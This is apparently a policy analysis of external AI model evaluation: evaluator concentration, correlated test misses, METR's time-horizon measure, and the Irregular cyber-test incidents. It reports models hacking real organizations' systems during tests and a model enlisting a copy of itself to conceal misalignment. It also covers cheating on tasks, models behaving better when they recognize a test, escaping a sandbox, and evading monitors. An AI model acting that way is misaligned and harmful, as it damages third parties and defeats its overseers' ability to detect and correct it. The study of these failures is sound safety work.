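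These requirements are a poor fit for universities. Academics need to publish, but OpenAI's public terms require them to get the company's written approval first. Many university laboratories have international staff, and Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict what information foreign nationals can see. It is unclear how many academics the rules keep out. Brundage and colleagues consider academia too large a pool of talent to ignore and propose extra training so that professors, postdocs and graduate students can take part in audits.

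Academics could build a reputation by testing released models, which they can do without an invitation. But Brundage and colleagues report that developers' terms of service can discourage this work, because researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or take legal action. Liability may also deter small firms, which have far less money than developers and might refuse to assess the riskiest models if they could be sued over an honest but damaging report.

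Few people are both skilled at drawing out a model's abilities and deeply knowledgeable in a field such as biology, which also limits how many organizations can do this testing.

### What the developers say

The Forum's August 2025 report states that few third-party organizations can carry out rigorous, secure assessments suited to their purpose. It gives METR and Apollo Research, two of the names that dominate the developers' lists, as examples of evaluators with their own methods. It also says that evaluators vary in quality, so developers have to select them carefully, and that the field cannot grow to the necessary size without a clear economic model.

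All of this is plausible and agrees with the costs described above. But the developers decide what counts as rigorous and secure, and they benefit if the public believes that very few groups qualify, because that belief excuses them for using so few testers. The report does not list the organizations its members considered or explain why any fell short. It also predates the new evaluators of 2026, so it is weak evidence about how many capable groups exist now.

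### Whether developers prefer a friendly group

A less charitable explanation is that developers could find more testers but prefer a small circle unlikely to embarrass them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing groups as too closely tied to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit.

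Personal ties between evaluators and developers are a legitimate concern, but they do not show that the evaluators are lenient. Some of METR's published findings have been quite uncomfortable for its hosts, such as its account of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to Anthropic. Both companies have worked with METR since then. This counts against the idea that developers drop any tester that criticizes them, although a developer might tolerate critical findings more readily than a public recommendation against release.

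The June 2026 lists also give some support to the cost explanation. Each group that looks for jailbreaks appeared for only one developer, while Apollo Research appeared for three. Expert red-teaming takes far less preparation than a standardized set of tests, so the cost explanation predicts more variety among jailbreak testers. However, a preference for sympathetic testers could produce the same pattern. A developer can often fix a jailbreak before release, but deception by a model is harder to fix and harder to explain to the public. A developer that wanted sympathetic testers would therefore want them most for deception tests, where Apollo recurs.

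Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **Refusals.** Developers publish some of the names of the testers they invited, but not of those they turned away. If capable groups with good security asked for access and did not get it, cost would be a poor explanation.
- **Invitations after bad results.** METR's record is encouraging, but it is the record of one evaluator. A fair test would compare how often developers invite testers back after favourable and unfavourable reports, including reports that the public never saw.
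- **Falling costs.** Standard contracts, shared secure facilities and longer engagements would all make it easier to use new testers. If these became common and the same names still filled the lists, preference would be the likelier cause.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to embed several organizations with differing viewpoints, avoid evaluators with which they have other significant business, and let evaluators say where they disagree. A shortage of capable groups might excuse a developer for embedding only one, but it would not explain refusing to publish its disagreements.

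OpenAI's first embedded group of four organizations only partly meets this standard. METR and Apollo will both look for misaligned behaviour, so OpenAI may get a second opinion on that. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He criticizes the limits on access but calls all four organizations good choices, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not simply choose the evaluators least likely to cause trouble.

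Developers may not need to choose lenient testers if fear of losing access makes every tester more careful. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. High costs could explain why there are so few evaluators, while dependence on the developers affects how those few behave.

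## How evaluators with similar methods come to miss the same problems

An honest evaluator can still miss a dangerous ability, and adding a second helps only if it is likely to catch what the first missed. A correlated miss occurs when several tests overlook a problem for the same underlying reason, and a long list of outside testers can hide one.

### How much a second test is worth

Suppose a model has a hidden problem, and each of two tests has a probability p of missing it. The probability that both miss it is:

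P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two misses. At ρ = 0, a miss by one test gives no information about the other, and at ρ = 1, the two tests always succeed or fail together. The chance that two unrelated tests both miss is p², and ρp(1 − p) is the extra chance from whatever the tests have in common.

If each test misses a problem 30% of the time, two independent tests both miss it 9% of the time. If the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.5, the probability that both miss it is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, more than double. When one test misses the problem, the other misses it 65% of the time instead of 30%.

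A weaker tester can therefore be the better second choice. If the second tester misses half of all problems but its misses are unrelated to the first tester's, the chance that both miss a problem is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. With a stronger second tester that shares some of the first one's habits, the chance is 0.195, so a developer that compared candidates only on individual ability would make the wrong choice.

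These probabilities are invented. To measure real ones, someone would have to plant problems in a model and have several evaluators search for them without being told what they are.

The same reasoning applies across companies. Suppose models from four developers all have the same hidden problem, and each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing it. Each developer could hire its own independent evaluator, or all four could hire the same one, which would find the problem in all four models or in none.

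| Outcome | Four independent evaluators | One shared evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| All four developers miss the problem | 0.0081 | 0.3 |
| At least one developer misses it | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Expected number of misses | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The shared evaluator misses no more problems on average than separate evaluators would, but when it misses one, it misses it in every company's model. Real cases would fall between the two columns, since one evaluator might spot a problem in one company's model and overlook it in another's.

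Whether one shared evaluator is worse than four independent ones depends on how the harm happens. If a single flawed model on the market is enough to cause a disaster, the shared evaluator is safer, because the chance that some developer releases one is 30% instead of 76%. But with four independent evaluators, there is a 99% chance that at least one finds the problem, and its client can then warn the others unless the finding stays confidential. A joint failure also leaves customers with no sound model to switch to, and it gives false comfort because four clean reports look like separate evidence but amount to a single piece.

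### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and uses the majority result. How much this improves reliability depends on whether the versions fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

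Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 on one million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million.

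Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 joint failures. Knight and Leveson calculated that the actual number was about 100 standard deviations above that.

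The shared failures were spread very unevenly across pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed in all of them, giving a correlation of about 0.59. Yet 126 of the 162 possible Virginia-Irvine pairs never failed together, partly because some programs never failed at all. The average correlation would therefore have been a poor guide to any particular pair.

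Some of the shared mistakes were conceptual. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail at a computer's limited precision. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several mistakes that others also made. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson offered several possible explanations, two of which apply well to AI testing. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or ordinary debugging may remove each programmer's individual mistakes and leave the misconceptions that many people share. If the second explanation is right, an evaluator's quality control could improve its tests while making its remaining errors more like those of other evaluators. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded from a formal model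 that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. A second AI evaluator that differs from the first only in its prompts or software may likewise add little.

Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result would hold for other software, because the programs in their experiment were short, were written by students, and all solved the same problem. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. Almost twenty years after the original paper, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described fault correlation as a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

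The analogy is also loose. The students answered a fixed question with a known right answer, while AI evaluators choose their own questions. METR and Apollo Research may fail in different ways because they look for different things. The students' programs failed so rarely that their correlations can't be used to estimate ρ for tests that might miss a third of all problems. But the students worked in isolation and AI evaluators do not, so the analogy could either understate or overstate the risk.

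### What evaluators have in common

Evaluators share an error most directly when they use the same test. Esposito and Zhang write a model's benchmark score as:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

In this equation, q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (for instance, from questions that leaked into its training data), ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the benchmark. If two evaluators run the same benchmark on the same model, the noise differs between runs and tends to average out, but the bias stays the same. Repeating the test therefore makes the result look more precise without correcting the bias.

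Private test questions should reduce this problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI companies, evaluators and customers. Switching from public to private questions brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. The paper treats the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so this result is mild support at best. It also cites earlier research that found benchmark use concentrating on a few standard datasets.

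Evaluators can also share software. METR (2026) moved its time-horizon tests onto Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute built. METR and the institute count as separate evaluators, but a bug in Inspect could distort the results of both. The risk seems fairly small because many people use the code and can inspect it. When METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models after the move, the new values generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. However, METR had changed its tasks at the same time, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the new software.

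Evaluators can also end up eliciting a model's abilities in similar ways. OpenAI wrote its setup guide for outside assessors in general, and METR received it for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a guide probably helps testers get more out of the model, but everyone who relies on it also adopts OpenAI's idea of how the model works best, so they could all overlook an ability that needs a different setup. METR suspects that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, which is a good reason for evaluators to vary both.

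A threat model is an evaluator's account of how harm could come about, and it determines what the evaluator looks for. METR concentrated on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and paid less attention to its alignment, because it thinks ability is currently the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control. That is a reasonable priority for one group, but if every group adopted it, alignment would get too little testing. A mistake in the specification could have misled all 27 programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so the researchers used a specification that had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. A threat model for AI mostly concerns harms that have not happened yet, so evaluators have much less to check it against.

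The people who write these threat models belong to the same small, close-knit field. Nonprofits mainly worried about existential risk have nearly monopolized the term "AI safety", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR shares a Berkeley coworking space with other AI safety groups, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Several senior people at METR and the British institute used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the private groups share some funders.

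Experience at a developer presumably makes evaluators better at drawing out a model's abilities, so this overlap has some benefit. More varied hiring might not solve the problem either. Knight and Leveson's students had degrees in subjects from astronomy to management science, and some had worked as programmers for years, yet they made the same mistakes.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluators could remove most of these overlaps if they chose to. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because it comes from the model. If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, every evaluator whose tests it recognizes will get the same misleading result, so ρ in the formula could be close to 1 even for two evaluators with nothing else in common.

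METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about METR's test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, such as the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was so open. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch worse tendencies like systematic power-seeking.

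Testers can infer a model's hidden tendencies from its visible ones only if the two are similar. A model that misbehaves clumsily in small matters could still carefully hide its misbehaviour in large ones. METR partly acknowledged this difficulty, saying it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the model might have learned to evade detection. By this reasoning, clean reports from several outside testers would not rule out hidden bad tendencies, since all the testers could be seeing the same good behaviour.

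Evaluation awareness probably distorts tests of ability less, because training usually pushes a model to do its best on them, although it could still underperform deliberately. It is likely to distort tests for deception the most, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each named only one outside evaluator for those tests in June 2026.

A second evaluator with more artificial scenarios would not help much there. Different evidence would help more, such as records of the model's ordinary use or its raw chain of thought, which METR could read for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the chain of thought is useful only while developers avoid training it to look innocent. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding this.

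### One yardstick for the whole industry

Flaws in a single measure, such as METR's time horizon, can have wide effects. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic compete over their scores on it, and that some people half-seriously credit METR's chart with holding up the global stock market.

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on software tasks of different lengths. This works only if the suite contains tasks that the model solves and harder ones that it fails. Lee (2026) explained in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the failures set the upper limit of the estimate.

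By early 2026, models failed too few of METR's tasks for it to estimate their time horizons precisely. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called the task suite "nearly saturated" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She noted that it has few very long tasks and that the human times for those are more often guesses than measurements. Lee quotes Cotra's colleague David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

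METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR scored cheating, and a confidence interval doesn't capture that uncertainty. The higher figure was well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of about 24, and both come from the same attempts. Another group that used METR's tasks and its usual scoring rule could easily get an estimate near 11.3 hours and mistake it for independent confirmation. Errors in OpenAI's own tests could also have affected METR's assessment, because METR took some of the company's benchmark scores into account.

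Critics object to what METR's tasks leave out. METR has acknowledged that automatic scoring makes its tasks less open-ended and less dependent on judgement, and that none of them involves other autonomous agents. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people who did them "exceedingly small" and biased. If he is right about the sample, the error affects every developer's score, because METR measures all the models against the same human completion times.

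Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with mechanical scoring favour well-defined tasks over the messier work of real jobs. His evidence includes OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This suggests that agents succeed half the time on real research tasks that would take a person a few hours, while METR's chart implies that the best models do so on much longer tasks.

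The comparison is inexact because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and its staff may give agents harder or vaguer tasks than METR does. Still, a different method gave a different answer, as an independent check should be able to do. Evaluators could miss a danger if their test suite lacks tasks hard enough to show how strong a model is, whereas the error Naam describes would make models look more capable than they are.

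### What the November revision changed

METR revised its time horizon measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its employees considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

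*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand and warrant caution.

The longer tasks should raise the ceiling on what the tests can measure, and the open-ended ones answer part of the criticism. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that much more work was needed. The times humans need for the tasks may still be a weakness. Newsroom America describes those for the new tasks as estimates, and Cotra had already warned about guessed times in March. The test of evaluation design also depends on the taste of METR's employees. Another group's staff might have found something useful in the same designs or rejected them for different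 reasons.

### The case for a common test

There is a good argument for keeping one measure despite its errors. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that when models outgrow a benchmark, scores on its replacement can't be compared with the old ones. METR's scale of human time made it possible to draw a single trend line through six years of models. It also allows comparisons between rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic used different evaluators, a difference in their scores might reflect only a difference in the tests.

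Shared errors can even cancel out. In Esposito and Zhang's notation, the gap between two models' scores is:

s₁ − s₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (ξ₁ − ξ₂) + noise

If a test inflates both models' scores equally, the gap between them is still a fair estimate of the difference in quality. But the biases may not be equal, since GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software. Equal biases also don't cancel when a model is judged against a fixed limit. METR had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the level of AI self-improvement that OpenAI's safety framework labels "Critical", and an error that affects all models equally would distort that judgement as badly as an error that affects one.

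A shared test also tends to depend on one organization for its results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. Outsiders can check METR's calculations using its published analysis code and raw data, but that material doesn't include the missing measurements.

The need for comparable results therefore justifies keeping a common test, but not relying on it alone. A developer could run METR's suite for comparison and also hire another evaluator who approaches the same risk area differently. The second test would cost money, but by the arithmetic above it could be worth having even if it were worse than the first.

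### Has a second evaluator caught what another missed?

In the accounts described so far, no evaluator or developer reports that one external evaluator found a problem that another had missed in the same model. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because developers have named more than one evaluator for few of their risk areas. Where they have, a miss would become public only if both groups published their findings in enough detail to compare. The incidents involving Irregular were operational faults, so they do not count as misses.

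The closest cases are ones where outside testers found problems that a developer's own staff had missed, as the American institute did with ChatGPT Agent and METR did with Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. These cases are good evidence that a fresh team finds new problems, but they do not show that a second outside team would add as much as the first, since two outside teams may resemble each other more than either resembles the developer.

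Secrecy makes it harder for evaluators to check each other's findings. On 5 November, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. If METR made a mistake, another evaluator would have little chance of finding it from the published report.

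Developers could use the tests they already commission to estimate how many flaws evaluators miss. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. Suppose one evaluator finds 20 flaws in a model, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. If the two searches were independent, the model would have about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 flaws, of which the evaluators have found 25. If the evaluators tend to find the same flaws, more than five remain hidden. A developer that receives both lists could publish these three counts without describing the flaws.

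## How one testing firm's error reached four developers

Developers who use the same evaluator can be exposed to the same faults in its equipment, as well as the same gaps in its methods. In 2026 the testing firm Irregular ran cyberattack tests in an environment that had live internet access by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used it to break into real organizations' systems. This is the best-documented case of one outside tester failing several developers at once.

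### The open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The environment did have access, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. Claude therefore had some reason to treat any real system it found as part of the exercise.

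Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in which the model had to help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a fictional medium-sized company. Irregular normally checks that invented company names do not belong to real companies, but this time it missed a little-known website with the same name. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the model attacked the real website and got into a live database.

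This happened rarely and late in long runs, which helps explain why nobody noticed. Irregular said it occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first review found it in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

The shared name explains only some of the damage. Anthropic's first review found three incidents, each in a different scenario:

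- Claude Opus 4.7 took data from the company that shared a name with its fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

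Irregular says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. All three incidents had the open connection in common.

### When the incidents happened and when the public heard

Most dates below come from the companies' own posts. The date of Meta's confirmation comes from Martin (2026), *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google's dates come from Constantin (2026), *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

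| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed first |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its test transcripts and stops all cyber evaluations |
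| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organizations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI; by its own account it tells all the relevant developers in late July |
| 30 July | **Anthropic** discloses |
| 4 August | **OpenAI** discloses |
| By 7 August | **Meta** confirms that one of its models was involved |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces that external cyber tests have resumed |
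| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reports **Google's** confirmation |

The earliest known incident happened in January, and nobody noticed the fault for at least six months. The internet connection could have been open before then. Constantin dates the incidents to May, and Anthropic's first post dated its earliest one to April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added the January case. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search its transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

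The number of affected organizations is less certain, and no company has published a total. Anthropic counted three in its first disclosure but gave no number for the January case. OpenAI reported one website, Meta one organization and Google three company systems. That makes eight plus the January victims, but the true number is probably lower because Irregular says that several customers' models attacked the same website. OpenAI's model and Claude Opus 4.7 probably attacked the same site, since each attacked one that shared a name with its fictional target. The first-hand accounts establish at least three organizations.

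Anthropic told Irregular about the fault, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything either. Sharing a tester helped here, because a fault found at one developer quickly led to warnings for the others. The last developer's public disclosure came 50 days after the first.

### Two other incidents in the same weeks

The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, arose in OpenAI's own testing, where the models escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. In Irregular's tests the models did not have to escape, because the connection was already open. The Hugging Face attack therefore provides little evidence about the risks of sharing an outside evaluator, but it prompted the review in which Anthropic found Irregular's error.

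The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gives models internet access and disables some safety filters to see what they can do. On 28 July, three days after an evaluation began, its security team detected unusual data transfers. OpenAI reports that the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detection. The institute identified 19 events, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models.

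OpenAI had named both Irregular and the institute as cyber testers for GPT-5.5, along with the American government's centre. The two look like separate sources in a list of evaluators and have different methods and funders, but neither had told the models clearly enough what they could do on the internet. The institute had at least named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, whereas none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. These omissions resemble a correlated miss, except that the shared gap was in how the testers controlled the models.

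### What stopped, and for how long

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, a week before the public heard about the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the internal tests restarted after a brief pause. The pause in external tests of unreleased models lasted longer, several weeks according to Reuters. Anthropic announced on 31 August that external tests had resumed but did not say when, so that pause lasted at most 39 days.

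A second cyber evaluator would not have helped during those weeks, because Anthropic had paused all external cyber tests of unreleased models. A developer that distrusts one outside setup has good reason to check all of them. Having many evaluators protects a developer if one firm closes or runs out of capacity, but much less if one firm's failure makes the developer doubt external testing in general.

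OpenAI also lost some testing because Irregular paused the evaluations in question, but OpenAI did not announce a general halt. Irregular later published results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with the firm. They may have been satisfied with the repair, or they may have had nobody to replace the firm, and their statements do not make clear which.

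#### New conditions for outside testers

Anthropic now asks every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, the environment should have no internet connection, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model, under close supervision, look for ways out of the environment, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor each run continuously so it can stop any that goes out of bounds.

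As another condition, Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If a prompt falsely states that the model has no internet access, the model has a reason to believe that the real internet is part of the simulation. An instruction not to access the internet still applies when somebody has configured the environment wrongly.

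These are sensible precautions, and checking the connection before each test would probably have prevented the incidents. But they take time, and Irregular says it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations on the new model and a comparison model. Like other fixed overhead, they burden newcomers most, so Anthropic's remedy could make external testing more concentrated.

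Testers and developers may also disagree about whether to block internet access by default. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, and the British institute think the best test of some models' hacking abilities may include controlled internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it could underestimate a model's abilities. Anthropic will consider exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

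#### Irregular's repair and its silence

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It says it fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July. It has promised closer monitoring, more manual review, a team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and a fresh check of invented names before each run. It also plans a white paper on running cyber tests safely.

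Irregular was less open about who else was involved. On 7 August, when only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had come forward, Martin asked whether other clients had had the same problem. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the firm could not "go into further details". ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* pointed out in August that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer. Google confirmed its involvement six weeks after Martin's question.

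Irregular later said it had told the relevant developers in late July, so it probably knew about Google when it refused to answer. It said it had waited for its customers to comment publicly before giving its own account, out of respect for their processes. Contractors normally treat clients this way, and Irregular may have been contractually required to. But waiting let Google decide when the public would learn the full extent of a failure at a firm its competitors also used. The Record noted that even Irregular's own account did not say how many incidents there had been.

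### Who was responsible

Lahav acknowledged at a Bloomberg conference on 3 November that Irregular had not set up the isolation controls as intended, and he blamed human error and time pressure. He also said the problem "was solved during the same day where everything happened". He presumably meant the day the firm learned of it, because the incidents date back to January.

The developers contribute to the time pressure, since they decide when an outside tester receives a model and when they want the results. Anthropic also had other opportunities to prevent the incidents. It wrote the inaccurate prompt, and it had transcripts in which models reasoned about whether the systems they faced were real. It has admitted that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the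 fact. Its company-wide security effort in the spring missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic's account is believable on these points because the admissions embarrass the company. The admissions may also make Anthropic look more careless than its competitors, whose public accounts are much shorter. OpenAI described a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment and promised to review how it works with outside testers. Meta said little beyond comparing its incident to the earlier ones. The Indian Express reported that Meta had promised a full retrospective.

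A rough calculation suggests that none of the four developers was checking carefully. If each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the open connection, the chance that all four would miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each had only a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which fits the outcome better. These probabilities are invented, and some of the developers may have used the environment only briefly, but having four customers makes an error more likely to be caught only if they inspect what they buy.

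A company that buys a security test usually specifies the targets, the excluded systems and the conditions for stopping, and assumes that the environment works as both parties think. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that buyers also need a contractual right to find out later whether their runs went through a faulty configuration. Such a clause would have made it easier to trace the affected customers, but it would not have revealed the fault, since Irregular did not know about it either.

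The models' behaviour also mattered. Irregular says the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the website lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily have exploited it. In July Anthropic similarly called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

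Anthropic based this partly on resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in the transcript after changing the evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not much change Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these simulations apply to the real world.

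A better-behaved model would probably have done less harm, but Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. Irregular is therefore mainly responsible for the open connection. The developers, who had more money, more staff and in some cases the transcripts, share responsibility for how long it stayed open. Legal responsibility is a separate question. Martin asked the companies whether the police had contacted them and whether any affected organization was considering legal action, but none answered.

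An outside investigation may give a firmer answer. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR had already helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The same few organizations therefore both test the models and investigate the accidents, and it is less clear who would investigate a serious failure at METR.

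### Other ways to lose an evaluator

Irregular's tests resumed within weeks. An evaluator could also stop testing for much longer, or permanently, and the chance of finding a replacement depends on why it stopped.

A security breach is probably the closest parallel to the Irregular case, because one break-in could expose several developers' secrets. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key for public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and increased its security spending. METR has reviewed internal models at four developers, and all four might suspend its access after a serious breach. Its autonomy tests would then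 stop, and no other private group on the developers' lists specializes in them.

An acquisition could immediately end an evaluator's independence, even though it would leave the staff and tests intact. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. This is secondhand, and neither company's account is public. But if the figure is right, a developer could easily afford most evaluators. Irregular, for example, was reportedly valued at $450 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery, which is less than a tenth of that price.

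After such a purchase, the evaluator would become the buyer's internal team, and rival developers would have an obvious reason to stop sharing unreleased models with it. The buyer and its rivals would then all need a new external evaluator. The risk is greatest for groups with investors, such as Irregular and Apollo Research. METR is a nonprofit without shareholders to buy out, although a developer could still hire its staff.

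If a testing firm became insolvent, all its work would stop at once, including the upkeep of old tests. A developer could hire another firm, but it could no longer compare a new model with earlier ones on the same private tasks unless somebody had preserved them. Neither METR nor Irregular looks close to insolvency, given their recent fundraising. A venture-backed firm with a few large customers is still vulnerable if several of them leave together, and one error that affects all of them is an obvious reason to leave. Meta named only Irregular for cyberattack tests of Muse Spark, so Irregular's closure would have left it with no named outside tester in that area, while OpenAI would still have had the two government institutes.

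The loss of key staff is harder to notice because the evaluator keeps its name and contracts, but its tests may become shallower or later. Apollo Research has a team of six embedded at OpenAI for four months, so two departures would remove a third of it. METR had already passed up a test of GPT-5.5 for lack of capacity, which suggests that it has few people to spare. A replacement from another group would first need to learn the developer's systems, and a short engagement could be almost over by then.

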